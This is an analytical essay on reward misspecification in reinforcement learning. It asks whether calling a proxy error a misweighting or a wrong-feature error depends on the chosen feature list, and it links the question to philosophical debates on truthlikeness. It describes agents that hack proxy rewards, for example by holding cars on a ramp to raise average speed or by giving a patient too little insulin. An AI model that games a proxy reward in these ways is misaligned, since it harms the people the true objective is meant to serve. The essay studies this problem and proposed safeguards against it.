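To make the weights easier to compare, the last two columns rescale both rewards so that a car at 20 metres per second counts for 0 and a car at 25 counts for 1. The rescaling adds the same number to all three weights, which doesn't change the ranking because there are always ten cars, and multiplies them by a positive number, which doesn't change it either.

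After rescaling, the rewards use the same two features and differ in one weight. One stopped car cancels the gains of 25 faster cars under the true reward, but only 4 under the proxy. Blocking the ramp speeds up nine cars, so it scores 9 − 4 = 5 points under the proxy and 9 − 25 = −16 under the true reward. Any penalty greater than 9 for a stopped car would have made the proxy rank the two situations correctly. With this feature list, the best-known ontological error in the study is a misweighting, because the proxy penalizes stopped cars too lightly.

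The size of the error depends on how long the stopped car waits. The car's penalty is the extra time it takes divided by the 10 seconds that each faster car saves, so a 3,000-second simulation would give a true penalty of 295 instead of 25. If the car could wait forever, no finite weight would be large enough. Blocking the ramp reduces the average time if the stopped car can finish within 140 seconds, in which case the two rewards agree.

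The example is simple because each car keeps to one speed. Real cars speed up and slow down, so a full list would have to count trips by everything that affects either reward, which could take a great many features. A designer might well prefer the shorter list of speed and commute time.

An earlier experiment shows that the problem isn't peculiar to invented numbers. In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, a 2021 paper on simulated merging traffic, agents trained with three different rewards produced these results at a simple merge:

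| Reward used in training | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles leaving per hour | Vehicles entering per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 18.95 | 1,725 | 1,769 |
| Average speed | 19.34 | 1,379 | 1,408 |
| Number of vehicles leaving | 16.21 | 1,804 | 1,865 |

Training on average speed instead of the original reward raised speed by 2% and cut the number of vehicles getting through by 20%. Fewer vehicles also entered the road, so the agents seem to have kept traffic fast partly by limiting the number of vehicles on it. The highest throughput came with the lowest speed. Throughput isn't the same as commute time, but both account for the vehicles that an agent can hold back when it is rewarded for average speed.

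### Cost and health risk in the glucose simulator

The glucose example raises a further problem, because researchers disagree about which of its rewards is the true one. In the text of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the proxy measures the patient's risk from very high or low blood sugar. The true reward is based on the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, a cost that might matter most to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. However, the paper's summary table lists minimizing health risk as the objective.

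Later papers by Laidlaw and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues use health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy. This reversal may have begun with the summary table, but it is also a natural choice, since most people would expect a medical device to put health before the price of insulin.

One possible feature list contains the amount of insulin used and the time the patient spends at each blood sugar level. Both rewards are in the span of this list if the expected number of hospital visits depends only on those times. The cost reward penalizes insulin and the levels that lead to hospital visits. The risk reward penalizes dangerous levels and gives insulin a weight of 0. In the original version, the proxy is the risk reward, so it lacks the true reward's penalty on insulin. The later version swaps the two rewards, so the proxy penalizes insulin and the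 true reward does not.

Swapping the rewards doesn't change the published label, since both versions use cost in one reward and health risk in the other, but it reverses the harm. The original proxy leads to too much spending on insulin, whereas an agent trained on the later proxy gives too little. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, such an agent often left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The later results test a different error with the same label, so they don't replicate the glucose row in the original table.

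Liu and colleagues left the glucose simulator out of their tests of the method that needs a feature list, because each reward in it has only one feature. They could have added other health measures from the simulator, but they judged that choosing a suitable combination would require knowing what the clinicians wanted.

### Counting the results again

The table below shows how the comparison changes as the examples are relabelled. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it. Pan and colleagues did not do this recount or the significance calculations that follow it.

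| Change of label | Misweightings in which true reward fell | Wrong-feature errors in which it fell | Scope errors in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published labels) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Political cost has a proxy weight of 0 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Shooting has a true weight of 0 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Unmonitored roads have a proxy weight of 0 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 2 | none left |
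| Speed and glucose examples use shared lists | 5 of 9 | none left | none left |

Relabelling political cost alone narrows the gap from 25% versus 75% to 40% versus 67%. Consistently treating an absent feature as having a weight of 0 also requires relabelling the shooting penalty and the unmonitored roads, which widens the gap to 43% versus 100%. After the last change, the two rates can no longer be compared.

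Even with the published labels, the examples give no real evidence of a difference between misweightings and ontological errors. Without the scope error, eight examples remain, and four of them were harmful, meaning the true reward fell. Of the 70 ways to give four of the eight the ontological label, 34 put at least three of the harmful examples in the same group. So if the labels had nothing to do with the outcome, a split at least as uneven as the published one would occur about 49% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.49). After political cost is relabelled, p is 1, because every possible split is at least as uneven as the resulting one.

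The study is too small to detect anything but an extreme difference. With four examples of each kind, p would be below 0.05 only if every example of one kind did harm and no example of the other kind did. The test also makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is, because it treats the examples as independent when several share a simulator. The researchers did not draw the examples at random from the proxies that designers use. The glucose simulator contributes a harmful ontological error but has no misweighting to compare it with. Without it, 1 of 4 misweightings and 2 of 3 ontological errors did harm.

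The result from longer training in Riverraid weakens the comparison further. If that misweighting counts as harmful, then under the published labels 2 of 4 misweighted rewards are harmful, compared with 3 of 4 wrong-feature rewards. If political cost is also relabelled as misweighting, the counts become 3 of 5 and 2 of 3, which is almost no difference.

An analyst who could choose a separate feature list for each example could get a much more impressive result. None of the nine proxies is a multiple of its true reward, so each can be written as either kind of error. If the analyst labels the five harmful examples misweightings and the four harmless ones wrong-feature errors, all five misweightings are harmful and none of the four wrong-feature errors are, with p ≈ 0.008. Swapping the labels gives the opposite conclusion with the same p-value.

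## What stays the same whichever features are listed

Recoding the features can change the label on a reward error, but it never changes the score that either reward gives a trajectory. Any measure calculated from those scores alone is therefore the same for every feature list. Researchers have proposed several such measures. Such a measure may still depend on other choices, such as how the environment is divided into states or which behaviour is used for comparison.

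### The ordering of policies

The simplest thing that stays the same is the order in which a reward ranks policies. Whatever features they use, all four engineers in the traffic example agree that the true reward ranks plan 1 above plan 2 and that the proxy reverses that order.

Two rewards can rank every policy the same way without being proportional. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, quote a theorem by Skalse and Abate about exactly when this happens. It covers tasks in which each step counts for slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. The rankings agree if and only if some combination of three changes turns one reward into the other:

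- Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a positive number.
- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. The agent gives back on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.
- S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to a green or a red light equally often, it makes no difference whether the agent earns 1 in both cases, or 2 after green and 0 after red.

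The theorem also covers the harmless change from R to R + 5, which is potential shaping with Φ equal to −5/(1 − γ) in every state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to test measures of distance between rewards, since a good measure should be 0 for exactly the pairs of rewards the theorem covers.

The ordering doesn't depend on the feature list, but it does depend on the environment. If the light turned green 60% of the time, the reward of 2 or 0 would average 1.2, and it might no longer rank policies in the same order as a constant reward of 1. The ordering also depends on which policies the agent can choose. Suppose a third traffic plan has a 40-minute delay and 10 hard accelerations:

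| | Delay (minutes) | Hard accelerations | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 30 | 4 | −34 | −32 |
| Plan 2 | 27 | 8 | −35 | −31 |
| Plan 3 | 40 | 10 | −50 | −45 |

If plan 2 were unavailable, the two rewards would agree.

The ordering is too strict to be much use as a test of proxies. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier result that if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then either they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same score. So a proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it is equivalent to the true reward or gives every policy the same score. To tell a slightly wrong proxy from a very wrong one, a designer needs to measure how wrong each one is.

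### The angle between the weights

The angle between the two sets of weights, drawn as arrows, is an obvious candidate for what stays the same. The table shows this angle for the same two traffic rewards on five feature lists. It omits the weights' minus signs, which don't affect the angle.

| Feature list | True weights | Proxy weights | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 18.4° |
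| T, A counted in tens | (1, 10) | (1, 5) | 5.6° |
| S = T + A, D = T − A | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 18.4° |
| C = T + 0.5A, A | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 26.6° |
| B = T + A, C = T + 0.5A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |

The angle can change even when the label does not. Counting accelerations in tens cuts the angle by more than two thirds, but the error is still a misweighting. Switching to S and D changes the label but not the angle, because that recoding only rotates, reflects and rescales the arrows.

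Skalse and colleagues point out another problem with the straight-line distance between rewards. R and 1,000R can be very far apart even though they rank all policies the same way, while a tiny multiple of R is close to its own negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

### The angle between rewards as functions of behaviour

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an angle that doesn't depend on the designer's features. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In effect, every designer has to use the long list from earlier, with one feature for every combination of state and action.

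The sets of frequencies an agent can produce form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners come from policies that never choose at random. With two states and two actions there are four frequencies, but the shape has only two dimensions because the environment fixes how the frequencies are related. Karwowski and colleagues discard the part of each reward that points out of this shape, since no change of policy can move the frequencies in that direction, and measure the angle between the parts that remain. This projected angle is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

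*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart under a closely related distance, which is 0 for the same ordering and 1 for the opposite ordering. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a right angle, so a projected angle well below 90° is a sign that the proxy is related to the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain why the true reward often rises at first and then falls as an optimizer pushes the proxy higher. The three traffic plans illustrate this. Suppose the city chooses among them at random. A policy is then three probabilities that add to 1, and the possible policies form a triangle. If the plans start out equally likely, the average true reward is −39.7.

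The optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first, this makes plans 1 and 2 more likely and plan 3 less likely, and the true reward rises too. When the true reward reaches −34.5, plan 3's probability is 0 and the path has reached a side of the triangle. From there, the optimizer can raise the proxy only by moving along that side, from plan 1 towards plan 2, and the true reward falls to −35.

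If the projected angle is less than 90° and the policy starts inside the shape, the true reward rises until the path meets a side. At each side the path turns, and the new direction can lower the true reward only if the projected angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the side. In the traffic example the two angles are 6.9° and 3.7°. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular shrinks along such a path, so a fall becomes more likely the longer the optimizer continues. A smaller projected angle makes a fall less likely, but the true reward falls in the traffic example even though 6.9° is fairly small.

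To see how common such falls are, they simulated grids, grids with a cliff, random environments and branching trees. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy progressively harder. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure comes from randomly drawn rewards in small environments, so it doesn't estimate how often designers' proxies go wrong.

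They also derived a rule for stopping in time, which a designer can use if they know an upper limit θ on the projected angle. The optimizer should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. In the traffic example, the gain is 11.0 per unit before the path meets the side and 0.7 after it. With θ at 6.9° the threshold is 1.3, so the optimizer stops at the side, where the true reward is highest. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

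### Dividing a state changes the projected angle

The projected angle depends on how the environment is divided into states. Suppose a traffic signal has two settings, and its controller chooses one each morning and one each evening. Neither choice affects later traffic. In the morning, setting 1 earns 1 point more than setting 2 under both the true reward and the proxy. In the evening, it earns 1 point more under the true reward but only 0.5 more under the proxy. Only the gap between the settings matters in each state, so the projected angle is the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), or 18.4°.

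Suppose an engineer divides the evening into 100 equally likely states by the last two digits of a serial number unrelated to traffic. The true reward has a gap of 1 in all 101 states. The proxy has a gap of 1 in the morning and 0.5 in each of the 100 evening states. The angle is now 5.6°, the same as if someone had changed the units of a feature by a factor of ten. Yet every policy that ignores the serial number gets the same two scores as before.

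Dividing a state changes the angle because the calculation gives every state the same importance, however rarely the agent visits it. An angle of 0 stays at 0, so the test for identical rankings still works. The fall in true reward is also more robust than the angle, because Karwowski and colleagues measure it from the policies' returns, and the division doesn't change the return of a policy that treats the 100 evening states alike.

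Skalse and colleagues prove that distances of this general type give upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent can lose by optimizing the proxy. The bounds hold only up to constant factors, so they are compatible with the change from 18.4° to 5.6°. EPIC, an earlier distance designed by Gleave and colleagues, doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, but it does depend on a distribution over states and actions that the user must choose. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither bound.

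### Correlation under a reference policy

Weighting each state by how often an agent visits it removes the problem with the serial number, because the visits that the single evening state had are divided among the 100 evening states. It also requires deciding whose visits to count.

Laidlaw and colleagues sample states and actions from a reference policy and calculate the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. They use a reference policy because, they argue, designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and the proxy works well over that range. They call the proxy correlated if r is positive, and they define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

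Requiring a positive correlation rules out proxies such as −R, which nobody would choose in good faith. The reference policy sets a threshold for bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopt this definition and note that it is less strict than an earlier one based on the ordering of policies.

For weighted sums of features, the correlation has a simple formula. Let w be the true weights, v the proxy weights, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features under the reference policy, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then

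r = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv).

If an engineer recodes the features by multiplying them by an invertible matrix M, the covariance matrix becomes MΣMᵀ and the weights become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w and (Mᵀ)⁻¹v. The top of the fraction is then

wᵀM⁻¹ × MΣMᵀ × (Mᵀ)⁻¹v = wᵀΣv,

so M cancels out. It cancels in the same way at the bottom, and r stays the same.

For example, suppose that under ordinary driving the delay T has a variance of 9, the number of hard accelerations A has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The top of the fraction is 1 × 1 × 9 + 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 11, and r is 11/√(13 × 10), or 0.96. Counting accelerations in tens multiplies their weights by 10 and divides their variance by 100, so their contribution to the top is still 10 × 5 × 0.04 = 2. Using the angle between the weights amounts to setting Σ to the identity matrix, which treats all features as varying equally and independently whatever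 their units.

The reference policy, however, can change r greatly. If it uses the three traffic plans equally often, r is 0.993, almost entirely because plan 3 scores badly under both rewards. If it uses only plans 1 and 2, r is −1, because the two rewards rank those plans in opposite orders.

Correlation can also change while the ordering of policies stays the same. For example, a car might make one three-step trip after another, with rewards of 0, 0 and 3 for the steps of each trip. If later steps count only slightly less than earlier ones, potential shaping can change these rewards to about 2, 1 and 0. The two reward functions rank all policies alike, so either would be a perfect proxy for the other. But under a reference policy that always drives straight to the destination, their correlation is about −0.87. A negative correlation between single-step rewards therefore doesn't prove that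 a proxy is bad.

### What the correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward over the reference policy. It applies to any policy that visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits. With both improvements measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the limit is

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

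Here χ² measures how far the new policy's state-action frequencies are from those of the reference policy. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that are rare under the reference policy. A gain in the proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward as long as behaviour hasn't changed too much, and a higher correlation allows a larger change.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r². When the frequencies change, the average of any quantity can move by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ² (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Rearranging gives the theorem, which does not refer to any feature list.

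In the traffic example, suppose the reference policy uses all three plans equally often and the new policy always uses plan 2. The theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 4.5 points, and the actual improvement is 4.7, from −39.7 to −35. By this definition there is no reward hacking, but Karwowski and colleagues' measure records a fall because they compare the final policy with the best one along the way, which scored −34.5.

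The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments, including the traffic simulator with average speed as the proxy. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, with a row for the reference policy:

| Traffic policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
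| Reference policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for changing action probabilities | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for changing state-action frequencies | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Optimizing the proxy freely produced a policy about 25 times worse than ordinary driving, but optimizing the same proxy with the proposed penalty produced one with half the reference policy's losses.

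In the glucose simulator, penalizing changes in action probabilities did not help. It gave a true reward of −74.8 thousand, compared with −72.6 thousand for the reference policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the action probabilities only a little, but the effects on the patient's blood sugar add up. Penalizing changes in state-action frequencies gave a true reward of −47.6 thousand.

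These results use the best penalty strength in each case, and the strength matters a great deal. At a quarter of the best strength, the traffic result was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Liu and colleagues object that the choice of strength relied on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have during training.

### Why two studies found opposite correlations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* also examines whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy and true rewards are weakly correlated. Pan and colleagues took one version of each agent from the first 1% of training and another from when its proxy reward was highest, ran each version 30 times, and calculated the correlation between the two rewards. The correlation was usually lower for the later version but still high, and several agents hacked their rewards anyway. The only negative correlation was for the proxy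 that uses average speed in merging traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues, using the same simulator, found a positive correlation for average speed.

The two results are compatible because the studies sampled different behaviour. Pan and colleagues used agents in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy that imitates a standard model of human drivers, who hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. In the earlier example with ten cars, blocking the ramp raised both average speed and average time, so the two rewards are negatively correlated in a sample that contains ordinary traffic and blocked ramps. If the road clears and all ten cars speed up instead, their trips get shorter as average speed rises.

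Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the rewards for single steps, whereas Pan and colleagues appear to have compared totals for whole runs. Within a run, the moments when traffic flows freely may score well on both rewards. But across runs, the ones in which a car waits longest on the ramp may have the highest average speed and the worst commutes. The correlation between speed and commute time can therefore change with the unit of comparison as well as with the behaviour, and I can't tell from the published results how much each contributed to the reversal.

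Laidlaw and colleagues observed the same change in their experiments. In all five environments, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down once they optimized the proxy.

### Later work and the choice of a reference policy

Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this approach. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of all the rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy, instead of adding a penalty to one proxy. This gives a tighter limit than the original theorem. For the switch to plan 2, it guarantees an improvement of 4.67 points, which equals the actual improvement.

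The method still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They also emphasize that the correlation does not limit the true reward in states that the reference policy never visits. They found that some agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited such states, because the network that estimates the change in frequencies had not been trained enough.

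In the version of their method that uses a feature list, Liu and colleagues also require the weights to be 0 or more. This condition makes the set of allowed rewards depend on the feature list, not only on its span. If the features are −T and −A, positive weights penalize delay and accelerations. The reward −(T + 2A) is allowed with this list because its weights are 1 and 2, but not with the list −S and −D, where its weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The second list does allow −D, which equals −T + A and rewards drivers for accelerating hard.

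To simplify the calculation, Liu and colleagues then recode the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, and apply the condition to the new weights. In general, this allows a different set of rewards from the one they started with.

Without such a condition, two engineers with different feature lists will get the same correlation if they use the same environment and the same reference policy. The environment is a fact about where the agent will act, although engineers can describe it wrongly. The reference policy is more of a choice. For the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues imitated an existing insulin controller, and for the COVID simulator they combined strategies that real governments had used with others that researchers had written by hand. Someone who included only the strictest governments' strategies could get a different correlation for the same proxy,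 and would also set a different standard for what counts as reward hacking.

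## The argument that the label is an artifact

Since the label on a reward error changes with the feature list, one might conclude that the label describes only how someone wrote the rewards down. The argument has three premises:

1. The same pair of rewards gets different labels on different feature lists.
2. No feature list is the right one, so the choice between lists is arbitrary.
3. If a classification changes with an arbitrary choice, it is not a fact about the thing classified.

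It would follow that "misweighting" and "wrong-feature error" are artifacts of notation, not facts about what is wrong with a proxy.

Premise 1 follows from linear algebra for every pair of rewards in which neither is a multiple of the other. Premise 2 depends on whether there is a reason to prefer one list of features over the others, for instance because sensors measure its features directly. Premise 3 is about classifications of every kind, and philosophers of science have disagreed about a similar principle since 1974.

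Some familiar classifications fit premise 3 well. The number 1,000 looks round in decimal notation but not in binary, where it is 1111101000. The reverse is true of 1,024, which in binary is a 1 followed by ten zeros. Nobody tries to find out which of the two is really round. Mathematicians do study whether a number is prime, which doesn't depend on the notation.

### Miller's objection to counting errors

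The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science makes progress even though its theories are probably all false, so he had to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition of closeness to the truth never ranks one false theory above another. Tichý proposed counting a theory's errors instead. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" makes one error and "cold, dry, still" makes three, so the first forecast is closer to the truth.

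In *Popper's Qualitative Theory of Verisimilitude*, Miller (1974) objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. In his example, weather is Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, can then be described as hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in the new words | Errors |
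|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The two descriptions in each row fit exactly the same weather, but the best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other.

Whether "Minnesotan" looks like an artificial compound and "rainy" looks simple depends on which words one starts with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definitions work equally well in reverse. Someone who started with the new words would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is just as complicated. The traffic features are also reversible: D = T − A looks contrived to an engineer who starts with delay and accelerations, but one who starts with S and D has to define T as (S + D)/2.

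Nelson Goodman made a similar point about simplicity in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Grue" seems complicated to an English speaker because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". The length of a definition is therefore a poor reason for rejecting a feature list, since it depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman still preferred "green" for making predictions, but for the historical rather than logical reason that people had long used it that way.

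### Reversals with numbers and with rewards

Miller's weather terms are true or false, whereas features are quantities, but he later gave a numerical version of the argument. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, sets it out with an example from Popper. Two theories predict the quantities x and y, which might be the speeds of two objects. A second pair of quantities is u = y − 2x and v = 2y − 3x.

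| | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 1 | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Theory 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Theory 2 is closer to the truth on both x and y, but theory 1 is closer on both u and v. The definitions are again symmetrical, since x = v − 2u and y = 2v − 3u. This is the same kind of recoding as the step from T and A to S and D.

Listing the features differently can also reverse which of two proxies has more wrong weights. In the traffic example, the true reward is −(T + A) and the original proxy is −(T + 0.5A). Suppose the city is also considering a second proxy, −(1.5T + 0.5A).

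| | Weights on T and A | Wrong weights | Weights on S and D | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1, −1 | | −1, 0 | |
| First proxy | −1, −0.5 | 1 | −0.75, −0.25 | 2 |
| Second proxy | −1.5, −0.5 | 2 | −1, −0.5 | 1 |

An engineer who uses T and A finds fewer mistakes in the first proxy, while one who uses S and D finds fewer in the second. But the second proxy is worse whichever list they use. Both proxies give too little weight to accelerations relative to delay, and the second gives them even less, so it misranks every pair of plans that the first misranks, as well as some others. For example, if a plan saves 2 minutes of delay but adds 5 hard accelerations, the true reward falls by 3 points and the first proxy falls by 0.5, but the second proxy rises by 0.5.

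Miller's argument is therefore a reason not to measure how bad a proxy is by counting its wrong weights. It doesn't show that all proxies are equally bad, because engineers can compare the proxies' rankings of plans without using a feature list.

### Are some properties more real than others?

One reply to Miller is that hot, rainy and windy are genuine properties, while Minnesotan and Arizonan are not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would reveal which properties are genuine, and that the basic terms of the best physical theory are our best guess at them. Britton's *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* argues that answering Miller requires a substantive theory of properties.

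This reply rejects premise 2 and does not dispute premise 3. It also makes closeness to the truth hard to estimate for anyone who doesn't yet know which properties are genuine. Suppose a forecaster learns only that it is rainy. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" must then have one error fewer than "cold, dry, windy", since the two forecasts differ only about rain. In Miller's vocabulary, it can have more errors. If the weather turns out to be hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy, windy" has three errors and "cold, dry, windy" has two.

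### Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

Tichý rejected the assumption that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. According to Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, he thought Miller had confused two ways of introducing the new words. If "Minnesotan" is shorthand within the ordinary vocabulary, a forecaster should translate it back before counting errors. "Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan" then becomes "cold, rainy, windy", which has one error. Tichý argued that if "Minnesotan" is instead a basic term of a separate language, that language has its own set of possibilities, and no sentence in it means the same as a sentence about hot, rainy and windy weather.

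The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a geometrical version of this argument, drawing on work by Graham Oddie. Two possibilities are adjacent if they differ in just one basic condition, as "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" do. Their supposed translations, "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" and "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", differ in all three conditions, so they are not adjacent. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, the supposed translations can't both be correct.

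This reply has consequences that are hard to accept. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum, and they normally regard the two formulations as the same theory. On Tichý's view, they might be different theories. Two groups of forecasters could also see the same weather and make what seems to be the same forecast, yet one group could be close to the truth and the other far from it.

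The reply is even harder to apply to rewards. A plan gets the same score whichever features an engineer uses to calculate it, and the optimizer receives only that score. Defining a reward as a formula together with its features would make Premise 1 false, because the four engineers in the traffic example would have four different pairs of rewards. But the label would then be a fact about formulas, which is the argument's conclusion.

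### Measures that survive translation

Others looked for a measure that doesn't change with the vocabulary. Barnes's *Truthlikeness, Translation, and Approximate Causal Explanation* proposes judging progress by how nearly a theory gives the correct causal explanation. Barnes had suggested in earlier papers that science aims at knowledge and not merely at truth. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre 2024) still measures distance from the truth but accounts for how uncertain each quantity is.

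Eyre turns the weather terms into numbers: h is 1 for hot and −1 for cold, and r and w represent rain and wind in the same way. Minnesotan becomes m = hr and Arizonan becomes a = hw. If errors in h, r and w are equally large and independent, errors in h, m and a are not independent, because a mistake about heat also affects m and a. Eyre's measure of distance accounts for this dependence, so in both vocabularies it gives "cold, rainy, windy" a distance of 4 and "cold, dry, still" a distance of 12.

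The choice of vocabulary makes no difference for the same reason that the feature list doesn't affect the correlation between two rewards. In both cases, a covariance matrix changes with the description and cancels the effect. But Eyre acknowledges that different assumptions about the errors would reverse the ranking. If the errors in h, m and a were independent instead, the two distances would be 12 and 4.

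That assumption could be reasonable. In a place where heat, rain and wind nearly always come together, a forecaster who wrongly expects a cold day will also expect it to be dry and still. A forecast of "cold, dry, still" then takes only one mistake, whereas "cold, rainy, windy" takes an unusual combination of mistakes. So Eyre's method replaces the choice of vocabulary with a question about how errors arise, which evidence could settle. Neither the forecasts nor the two traffic rewards contain that evidence.

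### Metres, yards and speeds

Raclavský accepts that closeness to the truth depends on a system of concepts and sees nothing wrong with that. He imagines two observers at the same distance from an object, one measuring in metres and the other in yards. Demanding that they report the same number would be absurd, and he thinks Miller's demand is absurd in the same way. To compare two theories, one should first express both in the same system.

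Miloš Taliga disagrees. In *O jazykovej závislosti niektorých ocenení pravdeblízkosti*, which Raclavský was answering, he argues that verdicts about closeness must not differ between languages when the situation is the same, a claim close to premise 3. He replies to Raclavský in *Why Verisimilitude Should Not Be Dependent on Conceptual Systems* (2008) that such dependence may be natural but is "hardly acceptable".

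The comparison with metres and yards is too weak to settle the matter. Changing from metres to yards multiplies every distance by the same number, so the nearest object is still the nearest, but Miller's change of vocabulary makes the closest forecast the furthest. Similarly, for rewards, measuring delay in hours does not change the label, but recoding the features can.

Speed is a better comparison, because its rankings can reverse too. Suppose a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour passes a cyclist going the same way at 20. Relative to the track, a seated passenger is faster than the cyclist. Relative to the train, the passenger's speed is 0 and the cyclist's is 80, so the cyclist is faster. Physicists call the track and the train frames of reference, and either choice is legitimate. Yet the passenger's speed relative to the track is an objective fact that anyone with the right instruments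 could check.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong. If a classification changes with an arbitrary choice, it is not a fact about the thing classified alone, but it may be a fact about that thing and the choice together. With that correction, the argument shows only that the label is not a fact about the true reward and the proxy alone. It can still be a fact about those two and a feature list. Using T and A, the original traffic proxy has one wrong weight, and an engineer who said that it shared no features with the true reward would be mistaken.

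Almost every harmful proxy is misweighted on some list of features and has the wrong features on another, so saying that *some* list gives a certain label conveys almost nothing. The label is informative only when people know which list the speaker means, and it matters only if there is a reason to care about that list. Drivers rarely say that their speed is relative to the road, because everyone assumes it. A team that always works with the same features can also leave its list unstated, but readers outside the team may assume a different one.

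### Where feature lists differ from frames of reference

Speeds are easy to convert. An observer who knows how fast the cyclist and the train are moving relative to the track can work out that the cyclist falls behind the train at 80 kilometres per hour. The formula is different at speeds close to that of light, but physicists know it too. Engineers can convert weights just as reliably between two lists of features with the same span.

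They can't convert the labels themselves. Consider two pairs of rewards:

| True reward | Proxy | Label using T and A | Label using S and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(T + A) | −(T + 0.5A) | Misweighting | Wrong feature |
| −(2T + A) | −(3T + A) | Misweighting | Misweighting |

In the second row, the weights on S and D are −1.5 and −0.5 for the true reward and −2 and −1 for the proxy, so both rewards still use both features. An engineer who knew only that a proxy was misweighted using T and A would need the weights, as well as the formulas for converting the features, to tell what label it would get using S and D. If a report of a reward error gives the label but not the weights, another team therefore can't restate the error using its own features.

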